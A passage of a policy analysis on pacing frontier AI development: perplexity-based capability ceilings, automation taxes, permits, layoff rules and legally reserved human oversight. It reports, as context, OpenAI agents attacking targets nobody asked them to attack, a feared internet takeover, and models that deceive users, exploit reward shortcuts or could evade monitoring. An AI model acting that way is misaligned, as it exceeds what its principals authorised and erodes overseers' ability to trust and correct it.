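The requests soon became more urgent. In a letter on 4 September, the lawmakers behind three US state laws on frontier AI called on all the leading companies to set up a mutually agreed pacing framework immediately (New York State Assembly, 2026). About a week later, in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued for slowing down straight away.

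Amodei gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. The second was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

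Amodei uses "pacing" to mean giving companies enough time to make each model safe and letting outsiders confirm that they have done so. Training would continue. Amodei thinks the 2023 proposals for a pause made little sense, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. Current models can deceive and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers could use an extra year or two to study how to prevent this.

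Amodei's first step is to give outside evaluators employee-like access. A team from an organisation such as METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, would work inside each company. Huamani and Chan report that evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both the training process and the finished model. Bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks similarly. Amodei committed Anthropic to this without waiting for others, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said OpenAI would do the same.

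The second step is for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. They would need government help, partly because competition law makes some such agreements difficult. The third is an agreement between democratic and authoritarian governments, for which Amodei describes four levels, from easiest to hardest:

1. **A ban on narrow, obviously dangerous uses.** Governments would agree not to use AI to produce biological weapons or let others do so. This would leave the pace of development unchanged.
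2. **Testing before release.** Developers would test models for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, possibly through a global standards body. This could delay a release, but unless the tests also covered internal use, a company could put the unreleased model to work on its next one.
3. **A speed limit on automated AI research.** Governments would restrict how quickly AI systems could develop improved versions of themselves.
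4. **A full slowdown or pause.** Governments would substantially limit the overall rate of AI development.

Amodei argues that the third level would give up little strategic advantage because progress would still be fairly fast, and compares it to Cold War treaties that capped missiles but left each side able to deter the other. The comparison helps explain why countries might accept such a limit, but it is less helpful on how to measure compliance, because inspectors can count missiles but have no agreed unit for the speed of AI research.

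Anthropic has since set its own limit on how fast it develops models. In a second essay, on 30 November, Amodei wrote that the company would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). Anthropic was also delaying the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment (getting a model to pursue the goals its developers intend).

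A fixed wait before a new model can be used to build the next one has more effect as progress speeds up. Suppose a company finishes a new model every 90 days and immediately puts it to work on the next one. A 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle to at most 104 days and slow the company by about 13%. If the cycle had shrunk to 14 days, the same wait could halve the pace. However good the models became, the wait would limit the company to 26 generations a year. But the previous model could keep working during the wait, so the real delay would be smaller. A company might also avoid the wait by improving a model continuously and never calling any version new.

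*Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Altman and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI also builds frontier models, publicly agreed with Amodei's call for a slower pace. Altman wrote that progress would still be rapid but slower than it could be, because safety measures have significant costs. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya objected that Amodei's plan would concentrate technological and economic power in Anthropic.

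Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, made the related criticism that Amodei's plan would let a few powerful companies in one country decide how fast the technology should advance, protected by a waiver from competition law. Gomez runs a smaller rival and so has a stake in the outcome, but the incentive he describes is real. The seven firms in the earlier model would profit from a joint limit on automation, and frontier developers could profit from a limit that kept newcomers from catching up.

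Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, said that until companies settle and publish their commitments, independent auditing would be a "voluntarily-provided, company-controlled" move. A company that lets evaluators in by choice can also decide what they see, or send them away. Compulsory access, which Amodei has called on governments to require, would partly meet this objection. Tabassi also wants scientifically valid ways to measure models, without which evaluators would have no firm basis for telling a company to stop.

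### Ceilings on measured ability

OpenAI proposed such a measure in November. Its chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that companies should compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Eight days later, *People must remain in control of the future* (Altman, Brockman and OpenAI) proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. A developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before passing each limit.

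To measure perplexity, a tester gives the model a text it has not seen and records the probability that it assigned to each word, or fragment of a word, before seeing it. For a text with n fragments and probabilities p₁ to pₙ,

loss = −(ln p₁ + … + ln pₙ) / n

perplexity = e^loss

If the model gives every correct fragment a probability of one half, its perplexity is 2, as if it were always choosing between two equally likely fragments. A perfect prediction would have a perplexity of 1 and a loss of 0. Since lower loss indicates greater ability, developers would limit ability by agreeing not to train a model whose loss fell below a set minimum.

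OpenAI runs this test on private code that it keeps out of training. GPT-3.5's loss was about 0.99, and OpenAI's models began to solve open mathematical problems once their loss fell to about 0.76, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as in the formula above, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1. That looks like a small change for such a large gain in ability, so negotiators would have to set a limit very precisely.

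Loss does have an advantage over compute because it usually falls when a better algorithm produces a stronger model from the same number of chips, an improvement that a compute cap misses. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a comment from a METR staff member making this point. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) observes that loss has also remained useful while many benchmarks have become obsolete.

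Under Pachocki's proposal, developers would commit not to cross common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they understood and could monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone. The Rupture Brief reports that the essay by Altman and Brockman names no outside verifier or government overseer. In *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary on that essay, Downes (2026) calls it a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is too dismissive, since the proposed limits are tied to measurements, but if companies judge their own safeguards, each can decide when it is ready to proceed.

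Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's loss curve. But pretraining loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage of training, which rewards a model for high-scoring answers. Much of the recent progress has come from that stage. The table shows some of Kaplan's figures, as collected in *Anthropic の研究* (oaoage, 2026), a Japanese news summary. The capability index is Anthropic's own measure of overall ability.

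| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Almost the same for all three Claude models | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | Almost the same for all three Claude models | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Almost the same for all three Claude models | 140 |

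GPT-4o and o3 have nearly equal losses but are 22 points apart on the index. If developers had agreed not to train any model to a loss below 0.89, they could not have trained GPT-4.5 but could still have built o3, which is more capable than GPT-4.5.

Kaplan also objects that developers could shift the score by changing how they train or how they format the test. The third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. Scher and colleagues give some reason for that worry in their draft, where they write that current models, especially those trained to reason, tend to exploit unintended ways of completing a task and to lie to users. A model that learns from rewards may learn to get the reward without doing what its developers wanted.

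In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give the example of a company that cheats on such a limit by training a model never to produce the letter Z. The model could be extremely capable, but it would give zero probability to any text containing that letter, so its perplexity on such text would be infinite. An auditor would notice this trick, but subtler ones would be harder to spot. It might be unclear whether a company was cheating or had a good reason to train its model differently.

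They still think a perplexity limit would help if a reasonable third party judged compliance. In their view, progress through reinforcement learning makes the limit incomplete but not harmful, and companies could add further limits later. Kaplan's third objection matters more if the shift to reinforcement learning makes models more dangerous at the same level of ability. The figures in the table do not show whether it does, because they measure ability, not behaviour.

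In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov found that among publicly downloadable models with the same perplexity, ability rose 52% as fast as it did at the frontier of downloadable models (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the same holds for the leading companies' private models, a perplexity limit could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to private models, especially if companies respond to the limit by putting more effort into later training.

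Companies are also hard to compare because each measures loss on its own code, so Kaplan considers only the slopes of the curves comparable. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily create one test for everyone. The third party would have to keep the test text secret, because a company that trained on it would get a misleadingly low loss. Companies would have little reason to do this on purpose, since it would make their models look closer to the limit than they were.

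Companies could also keep improving their algorithms while they waited for permission to pass the limit. A company could then use all its accumulated improvements at once if the limit rose or if it broke the limit. Larsen and colleagues call this an overhang, and they would prefer a version that also restricted progress on algorithms. That version would bring back the policing of research, the hardest part of the draft treaty.

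Kaplan proposes combining several measures, including a model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Evaluators inside the companies would help check these measures. A combination would be harder to game than loss alone, and the third measure would track the danger that concerns Amodei most. But negotiators would have more to disagree about, since they would have to decide what happens when only one measure crosses its limit.

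### Models already in use

Most of these limits do not restrict existing models. The draft treaty preserves access to current AI by design, and a perplexity limit applies only to models that developers have yet to train. Under either, the claims office could keep automating with its current model.

Limiting development could speed up automation. If companies had to stop large training runs, they could use the spare chips to run existing models, which would probably make those models cheaper. In the seven-firm example, lowering the cost of AI from 0.3 to 0.2 would raise the share of positions that competing firms automate from 65% to 75%. A cap on computing power, measured in gigawatts, could counteract the fall in cost by keeping computing power scarce.

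Governments would find it especially hard to restrict models that anyone can download. The draft treaty lets anyone keep up to 16 chips outside monitored facilities, and the insurer could run gpt-oss-120B on a single H100. A halt to development would protect only the work that no existing model can do, and each new model released before the halt leaves less of that work.

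## Limits on putting AI to work: taxes, permits and layoff rules

To slow the use of existing AI models, governments have to target the organisations that deploy them. They can tax automation, require approval before an AI system acts alone, or restrict layoffs of people whose work it takes over.

### What an automation tax would tax

*34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists taxes on data centres, chips, data, AI products and employers that automate. These taxes differ greatly in how much they would affect a firm's choice between a person and a machine.

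The most direct version taxes the work itself. The News International's *Bill Gates has a plan for AI taking human jobs* (2026) quotes the Microsoft co-founder's proposal to define a unit of labour and tax it equally whether a person or a machine supplies it. In *Bill Gates wants to tax robots to deter businesses from replacing humans*, Pringle (2026) reports Gates's complaint that the tax system encourages companies to replace people. The Tax Foundation, a US think tank, disputes this because companies can deduct everything they pay their workers from taxable profit but cannot always deduct the full cost of equipment. Both points can be true, because the deduction lowers the tax on profits, while payroll tax makes workers more expensive and does not apply to machines.

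Taxing automated work requires a way to count it. Douglas Holtz-Eakin, president of the American Action Forum, asks "What counts as one robot?" in Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026). Counting is also difficult in the claims office. If AI drafts let ten officers do the work of twenty, and the other ten leave for other jobs over several years, no position passes to a machine on any particular date. A new insurer that never employed claims officers would have no replaced positions to count. A tax authority could compare each insurer's payroll with the number of claims it settles, but it would then also tax an insurer that had only simplified its forms.

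AI companies already bill customers by the number of tokens, or fragments of text, that a model reads and writes. *Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes a token tax, a percentage surcharge on those bills. In *Start collecting an AI "token tax" now*, Weinberg suggests a rate of 10% because it roughly matches what employers pay in payroll taxes.

The charges are set at the same percentage but differ in amount. In the seven-firm example, AI costs 30% of the wage it replaces, so a 10% surcharge on AI is only 3% of the wage. The table shows how each charge would affect automation in that example, assuming token charges are the AI's only cost.

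| Charge | Cost per automated position (wage = 1) | Share of positions automated |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 65% |
| 10% surcharge on tokens | 0.03 | 62% |
| Same amount as a 10% payroll tax | 0.10 | 55% |
| Tax that closes the over-automation gap | 0.30 | 35% |

A percentage surcharge also shrinks as AI gets cheaper, which is when firms have the most reason to automate. A fixed charge per token would avoid this, but the number of tokens in a sentence depends on its language and on the software that splits it up. A provider could cut its tax by splitting text into fewer, longer tokens. Irwin and colleagues would therefore set separate rates for different families of models.

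Which customers pay the tax matters even more. In *The future of tax policy*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) favor token taxes that fall on consumers and exempt sales between businesses, and Irwin and colleagues agree. Someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe would pay the tax, but a claims office that uses AI would not. Such a tax could replace some of the revenue that governments lose when wages fall, but it would do nothing to slow automation at work. Korinek and Lockwood see that as an advantage, and compare taxing computing power to taxing steel during the industrial revolution. Tom Steyer, then a candidate for governor of California, proposed the reverse, a token tax on large-scale corporate use that would spare consumers, according to Bloomberg Government. A treaty that required a token tax without specifying who pays could lead to either version.

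A bill before the US Congress would do more to slow deployment. According to *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026), AI companies would pay tax on the value of the tokens they sell or their revenue from AI products, whichever is higher. For downloadable models, the company running the model would pay the tax if it used the model to reduce workforce costs. An insurer might say it installed the model to answer policyholders faster, and the tax authority would have to prove otherwise.

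The *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. Congress, is not in force. Its official record shows that its sponsors introduced it on 6 August and that it went to two committees. In Thomson Reuters' *Republicans hesitant on AI taxes, says expert*, Rohit Kumar of the accounting firm PwC says he is "not hearing anything" from Republicans on taxing AI.

Taxes on electricity and hardware are easier to collect but barely affect the decision to automate. Leddy, in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*, describes a US bill that would charge large data centres one cent per kilowatt-hour. An H100 chip and its share of the cooling use 1.4 kilowatts, so the tax would be about $120 a year for a chip that cost roughly $31,000 in 2025. A tax on the number of calculations has a different flaw. Irwin and colleagues point out that if a provider halves the calculations its model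 needs to write the same text, its tax also halves, although the model replaces just as much human work.

### A rate that follows the labour market

Nobody knows whether AI will mostly replace workers or mostly make them more valuable, and the right tax depends on the answer. Choi and Connell (2026), in *AI Deceleration (or Acceleration) by Taxation*, model both possibilities and find that any fixed policy causes large losses in one of them. They propose a national tax on AI use whose rate rises when real wages fall and turns into a subsidy when they rise. An independent body would set the rate based on changes in wages or the unemployment AI causes. The government could start with a low tax and adjust it, without having to guess η, the share of lost wages that new jobs or benefits replace in the seven-firm model.

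The Casar bill also has a tax rate that rises with the general unemployment rate. That figure is available every month, but it goes up in any recession, so a banking crisis could raise the tax on AI users. Measuring only the unemployment that AI causes would be fairer, but economists disagree about how to do it. Either measure would lag, since a firm decides to automate months before anyone loses a job.

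Serena Booth, a computer scientist who supports the bill, argues that the tax will raise little revenue if predictions of mass job losses are wrong. This seems too reassuring, because AI companies would owe the tax on their sales even if their products made workers more productive and nobody lost a job. Choi and Connell find large welfare losses in that case when the rate is fixed.

### When only some countries tax

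If one country taxes data centres, companies can build them in another. Tax Foundation researchers quoted by Leddy warn that ending US tax breaks for data centres could drive investment overseas. The claims office could use a foreign data centre almost as easily as a domestic one, so such a tax might move the servers without saving any claims officer's job.

Irwin and colleagues would instead collect the token tax where the customer is. An AI company could not avoid it by running its models in a low-tax country, and countries without AI companies of their own would receive revenue. But the insurer could avoid its own country's tax by paying a contractor abroad to process its claims, because the contractor's AI bill would arise in the contractor's country. To prevent this, the insurer's government would have to tax the AI work inside imported services, which it cannot see on the invoice.

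The insurer could also stop paying for tokens by downloading a model and running it on its own chips. Irwin and colleagues treat this as an unsolved problem and suggest research into an international register of advanced chips. Such a register would probably miss a small model running on one chip, although that model might be good enough to handle burst-pipe claims.

Countries may also face retaliation. The United States threatened tariffs against European countries that taxed digital services, which were sold mostly by American companies. Irwin and colleagues think a regional group such as the European Union (EU) would be harder to intimidate than a single country, because companies want access to its market.

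### The minimum corporate tax as a precedent

Governments have tried before to stop countries from undercutting one another on tax. In 2021, more than 135 countries joined an initiative under which multinationals with revenue above €750 million would pay at least 15% tax on their profits in each country where they operate, according to the International Bar Association's *Unpicking Pillar Two*.

The rules use a top-up tax to bring the rate a company pays to 15%. Suppose a company makes €100 million in profit in a country that taxes profits at 5%. Leaving aside some deductions, it owes another €10 million. The low-tax country can collect this first. If it does not, the parent company's home country can, and under the original rules other countries could collect it as a last resort. Since the company pays €15 million either way, a low-tax country that declines the extra €10 million leaves it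 for another country to collect.

This reverses the usual temptation to stay out of an agreement. *Do Tax Havens Win Under Pillar 2?* (Speck, 2026) relays a report that Guernsey, Jersey and Bermuda expect substantial windfalls. Ireland expects €5 billion from the 15% rate next year and €3 billion a year in the longer term (The Irish Times, *OECD ‘top-up’ corporate tax to deliver €5bn boost to exchequer next year*, 2026).

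The United States withdrew from the global minimum tax agreement in January 2025 and threatened to retaliate against countries that applied the agreement's top-up taxes. A year later, 147 countries and jurisdictions agreed to a compromise. Wolters Kluwer's *The Side-by-Side Package and the fate of the Global Minimum Tax* explains that, for financial years starting from 1 January 2026, US-headed groups no longer owe top-up taxes to other countries on profits earned outside those countries. They still owe any top-up tax that a country charges on profits earned within its borders. Only the United States had qualified for this exemption at the time of the package, but other countries can apply. The members will review the arrangement by 2029. A Dutch bill, Tweede Kamer's *Wet veiligehavenregels Wet minimumbelasting 2024* (2026), would write the new exemptions into national law.

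The compromise also lets countries compete for data centres by offering tax breaks linked to spending or production. These can be worth up to 5.5% of a company's payroll or of the yearly depreciation of its buildings and equipment in that country, whichever is higher. For a data centre that depreciates by €1 billion a year, that would allow €55 million of tax breaks without any top-up tax.

The minimum tax does not limit automation. Equitable Growth's *Tackling AI, taxation, and the fair distribution of AI’s benefits* notes that the tax does not explicitly address AI, and in the seven-firm model a tax on profits does not change how much a firm automates. But an automation tax could use the same top-up mechanism. If the contractor's country did not tax AI work, the insurer's country would charge the difference when the insurer bought the service, giving the contractor's country a reason to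 collect the tax itself.

Large companies already keep accounts of their profits, but no comparable accounts exist for automated positions. A minimum tax on what companies spend on AI would be easier to copy than a minimum tax per position, though it would miss companies that run their own models. The American exemption suggests that the United States may tolerate taxes on activity inside another country more readily than taxes that reach across borders. Its threats over digital services taxes are evidence against this, since those taxes also applied to sales within a country's own market.

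### Approval before AI acts alone

A firm can automate under a tax as soon as it is willing to pay, but a permit requirement makes it wait for a regulator's approval, however much money automating would save.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei bases his proposal on aviation regulation. Independent testers would examine powerful AI models, and the government could block or reverse a model's release if the risks were unacceptable. Such a permit covers the model, not the job it does. Once a model had passed, an insurer would need no further permission to let it refuse claims. A permit would slow automation in a particular field only if it covered a use, such as refusing an insurance claim without human review.

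Driverless taxis already need permits of this kind. California issues separate permits for testing cars with a safety driver, testing them without one, and offering them to the public, so a company cannot expand as fast as it can build cars. In August 2023, the state allowed Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, to charge for driverless rides across San Francisco at any hour. That October, another car threw a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which hit the pedestrian and dragged them while trying to pull over. Later that month, California's Department of Motor Vehicles immediately suspended Cruise's driverless permits because it considered the cars unsafe and found that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise stopped its driverless service nationwide within days, and General Motors stopped funding it in December 2024.

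The regulator could act so quickly because it did not need to prove how much harm the cars would do. It also stopped one company but not its rival Waymo, whereas a tax increase would have affected both. Withdrawing a permit works less well once people depend on the system. If the insurer had dismissed its claims officers two years earlier, suspending its permit would leave policyholders waiting for somebody to read their claims. A regulator might hesitate to do that, so the permit should probably require a plan for running the service without AI.

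Firms can avoid a permit for autonomous decisions by having a person approve each draft, unless the rule demands real oversight. Permits are also hard to keep current. Amodei writes that a drug typically takes seven to eight years to get through the regulatory process in the United States or Europe. The insurer's AI provider may release several models in a year. Insurers will run outdated systems if every update needs a new approval, but if no update does, the regulator soon won't know how the systems in use differ from the ones it approved.

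Insurers can have claims decided anywhere, whereas a car has to be in California to drive there. A regulator can still enforce rules on an insurer, because the insurer needs a licence to sell policies. Permits should therefore work best across borders in fields that governments already license, such as medicine, banking and insurance. Dodwell (2026), in *AI’s looming impact on jobs warrants some brakes on development*, calls for globally agreed rules, comparing them to the testing of drugs before sale. More modestly, countries could accept one another's permits if they use the same tests, as aviation authorities often do with aircraft.

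### Rules on dismissing people

Chinese courts have gone furthest in limiting layoffs caused by AI. A technology company in Hangzhou employed a quality assurance supervisor, identified as Zhou, to work with language models. When AI took over the job, the company offered Zhou a lower position, with pay cut from 25,000 to 15,000 yuan a month. Zhou refused, and the company ended the contract and offered 311,695 yuan. An arbitration panel found the dismissal unlawful, and the company then lost in two courts, according to the Hangzhou government's *Chinese court defends labor rights in new AI-replacement case* (2026).

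Chinese law lets an employer end a contract if a major change in objective circumstances makes the contract impossible to perform. The appeal court held that the company's reasons did not meet this condition and did not amount to downsizing or operational difficulties (quoted in KPBS, 2026). According to Caixin Global's *Chinese Courts Rule Companies Cannot Fire Workers Simply to Replace Them* (2026), the rulings require an employer that adopts AI to retrain the worker or offer a reasonable new position.

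A Beijing arbitration panel reached a similar result for a worker who had collected map data by hand since 2009. The employer switched to automated collection in early 2024, and the city published the case as guidance in December 2025, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026). The panel treated the switch as the company's own choice rather than an unforeseeable event.

These rulings make it more expensive to replace workers with AI, but they do not forbid it. The Hangzhou company had to pay more than 260,000 yuan, according to eWeek's *Chinese Court Sets Limits on AI-Driven Firings*. That is a little over ten months of Zhou's old salary. If AI saved the company 70% of that salary, as in the seven-firm example, the company would recover the money in about 15 months. A company could also wait for workers to leave and not fill their jobs.

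Elsewhere, employers mostly face general rules on layoffs that are older than today's AI.

| Place | Rule in force | Must the employer justify the layoffs? |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | The 1998 directive on collective redundancies requires employers to consult workers' representatives, notify a public authority and normally wait 30 days | Not under the directive, but often under national law |
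| South Korea | The Labor Standards Act requires efforts to avoid layoffs and 50 days' notice to workers' representatives, with consultation | Yes, by urgent business need |
| United States | The WARN Act requires larger employers to give 60 days' notice of plant closures and mass layoffs | No |

Since March 2025, New York State has asked employers on its layoff notice form whether AI or automation contributed to the layoffs. The answer doesn't affect whether the layoffs can go ahead. A government that wanted to tie a tax to AI layoffs would need this kind of record, but the tax would give employers a reason to answer "no".

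A notice period delays each layoff once. If every insurer has to wait 60 days, they all automate 60 days later and continue at the same speed. Requiring employers to have a good reason for layoffs can have a larger effect, because it prevents some of them, but courts then have to judge business decisions. Governments could also charge employers for layoffs, as two of the taxes on Ramzanali's list would do, or pay them to keep staff. Amodei favours tax incentives for retention and wage insurance, and accepts that they would make the economy less efficient. Some of the retention incentives would go to employers who had not planned any layoffs.

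### What labour and trade agreements could require

Conventions of the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work, bind only the countries that ratify them. The ILO's 1982 convention on dismissal requires employers to have a valid reason for dismissing a worker, which can include the operational needs of the business. For layoffs caused by new technology, employers must also consult workers' representatives and notify the authorities. Even if every country ratified the convention, it would therefore slow such layoffs but not prevent them. Neither the United States nor China has ratified it.

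Michael Santoro and Brewer Stone argue in *AI at Work Is a Global Governance Stress Test* (CLS Blue Sky Blog) that the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, which protects the right to work, already forbids states to stand by while automation displaces workers. On their reading, states must at least fund retraining and help people find new jobs. The United States signed the covenant in 1977 but never ratified it, and the duties are too general to settle whether an insurer may automate 35% or 65% of its positions.

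Their practical proposal is that employers assess how an AI system affects workers before installing it, again after six months, and then every year. Without a proper assessment, a court would presume that a dismissal was unlawful unless the employer proved otherwise. Governments could also require the assessment from companies that bid for public contracts. Countries could write this into a trade agreement fairly easily, because each would enforce it through its own courts and purchasing rules.

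The World Trade Organization (WTO) cannot make its members adopt labour standards, which members declared in 1996 to be the responsibility of the International Labour Organization (ILO). Santoro and Stone suggest that the WTO could schedule commitments to open digital trade to follow labour assessments and funding for displaced workers. WTO rules could also obstruct a limit on AI use. A country must generally treat foreign suppliers no worse than its own in the service sectors it has opened to them, so a token tax on all sellers would be easier to defend than a top-up charged only on imports. The rules contain no general exception for protecting jobs.

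Regional trade agreements can go further. The 2020 agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada lets the United States act against goods from an individual Mexican factory that denies workers the right to organise. A similar clause could penalise an insurer's contractor that ignored notice or consultation rules. Such a clause would be much harder to apply to a limit on the speed of automation, because nobody could tell from one workplace whether a country was over the limit.

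### Cheaper services and protected firms

Critics object that all these limits deprive people of cheaper and better services. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a US think tank, argues in *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* (2026) that automation lowers prices, which raises consumption and investment and eventually creates more jobs. It would rather spend on training and unemployment insurance than slow the technology. Delay can also lead to avoidable deaths, for example if driverless cars are safer than human drivers and a permit requirement holds them back for a year.

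Irwin and colleagues answer that "eventually" can be a long time. Between about 1790 and 1830, British output per worker rose rapidly while real wages stagnated, so a worker could have spent a career waiting for the gains. This is a good reason to help workers during the transition, but it does not show that a tax on AI would help them more than the training and insurance that ITIF prefers. The case for slowing automation is stronger where such help cannot keep up or where a mistake would be hard to reverse, and much weaker for services that many people cannot afford now, such as legal advice.

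Limits can also protect established firms from competition. A large insurer can spread the cost of a permit over millions of policies, while a new one may not be able to pay it. Governments could exempt small companies, and Irwin and colleagues would apply their token tax only to AI companies above a revenue threshold. But an exemption based on the number of employees would favour companies that had automated nearly everything.

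Layoff rules have the opposite effect. They restrict the insurer with twenty claims officers but not a competitor that opened with none. If the competitor's policies are cheaper, customers will move to it, and the older insurer may then have the operational difficulties that even the Hangzhou court would accept as grounds for dismissing staff.

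## How laws reserve positions for human overseers

A firm can pay an automation tax or wait for a permit and still have nobody overseeing its AI system. Some laws prevent this by reserving a position or a decision for a person. These laws take five forms, which preserve very different numbers of positions.

Suppose the insurer handles 60,000 claims a year and refuses 12,000 of them. An officer works 1,500 hours a year and needs half an hour to decide a claim by hand, which is why the office used to employ twenty officers. For most of the forms, the number of positions preserved is

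positions = n·t / H

where n is the number of decisions a year that a person has to handle, t is the hours spent on each, and H is the hours one person works in a year. The table applies this to the office, with made-up values, from the weakest legal form to the strongest.

| Legal form | What the insurer must do | Positions preserved | How the insurer can shrink them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right to review | Have a person review a refusal if the policyholder asks | 0.4, if 5% ask and each review takes an hour | Make it tedious to ask |
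| Duty to assign an overseer | Put a competent person in charge of watching the system | At least 1, with no number set | Give that person several systems to watch |
| Reserved decision | Have a person decide every refusal | 4 at half an hour each, 0.13 at a minute each | Let AI draft the refusal and cut the time |
| Fixed staffing number | Employ one officer for every 6,000 claims | 10 | Count all the burst pipes in one building as a single claim |
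| Ban on autonomous operation | Have a person decide every claim, paid or refused | 20 at half an hour each, 0.7 at a minute each | Let AI draft everything and cut the time |

A legally stronger rule can preserve fewer positions than a weaker one. If officers spend one minute on each claim, a complete ban on autonomous decisions preserves less than one full-time position, while the staffing number preserves ten. Lawmakers who want to preserve real oversight therefore have to set a minimum time per decision, or a maximum number of decisions or machines per person, which few existing rules do.

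### Europe's duty to assign an overseer

The EU's AI Act of 2024 contains the best-known duty to assign an overseer. The duty applies to systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants. The current wording, given in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires the company that supplies such a system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it runs. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret or override its output, and halt it with a stop button or something similar. The supplier must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking.

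A separate article requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, as the guide *EU AI Act human oversight* explains. Neither article sets a number of overseers or limits how many systems one person may watch.

The guide identifies only one case in which the Act sets the number of overseers. If an AI system identifies people remotely, for instance by their faces, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The recital that the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces allows one of them to be the system's operator, so the rule may add only one position. EU or national lawmakers can also waive the second check if they consider it disproportionate in policing, migration, border control or asylum, which are probably the fields where such systems are most useful.

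The Act's list of high-risk uses includes risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance, but not the settling of property claims such as the burst-pipe claims. A system used for something on the list can also be exempt if it only prepares a file for a human decision and does not profile people. An employer therefore has a reason to describe its system as preparatory, regardless of what the person at the end of the process actually does.

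Article 14 does not apply yet. It was due to take effect for the listed uses on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which came into force six days earlier, postponed it to 2 December 2027. For AI in products such as lifts and medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028. The regulation cites late technical standards and national authorities that were not ready as reasons for the delay.

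The postponement also gives firms longer to install systems that the Act will not cover. A system already in use when the rules take effect falls under them only if its design later changes significantly. The exception is systems intended for public authorities, which must comply by August 2030. An employer could therefore install a screening system in November 2027 and have no duties under Article 14 unless the design changed significantly. Suppliers often replace their models, so this exemption may not last long, but someone will have to decide whether a new model counts as a significant design change.

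Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires only that effective oversight be possible, which a supplier can show with a manual and a stop button. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) sets a higher standard, calling oversight meaningful only if it is active and improves the system's decisions. To apply that standard, a regulator would have to compare decisions made with and without the overseer.

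### Who may dismiss a driver

App companies such as Uber use algorithms to assign work, set pay and dismiss people. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) reports that about 43 million people in the EU work through such apps. It also cites a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas, nearly a third of whom said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once. Nearly half of those deactivated were later cleared of wrongdoing. The survey results are self-reported, but they suggest that having a person review each case first would have prevented many mistakes.

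The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, reserves work for humans in several ways. Only a human may decide to suspend or dismiss a worker, or make any other decision that harms them as much. Workers can demand an explanation and a review of other significant decisions. Platforms must have enough staff to oversee their systems, with the authority to override them, and may not punish those staff for doing so. Without that protection, an overseer who feared losing their job would have little reason to contradict the system.

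All but four EU countries missed the 2 December 2026 deadline to write the directive into national law (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline*). The four were Italy, Estonia, Slovakia and Lithuania (Haász, 2026, *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre*). Simet and Bacciarelli found that eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft. The EU's court can fine countries for such delays, and in 2025 it fined Germany €34 million for its delay in protecting whistleblowers.

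A platform can shrink this reservation by having someone click through the algorithm's decisions, but Dutch cases under older law suggest that this can be risky. In 2023, an Amsterdam appeal court held that humans at Uber had played little more than a symbolic part in dismissing several drivers, so the decisions counted as automated. In August 2026, Dutch regulators fined the company €825 million for dismissing drivers through automated systems. The EU's general data protection law, which already restricts significant decisions made solely by machine, also covers the claims office. A policyholder whose claim the AI refuses on its own can therefore ask for a person to intervene, which is the weakest form of reservation in the table.

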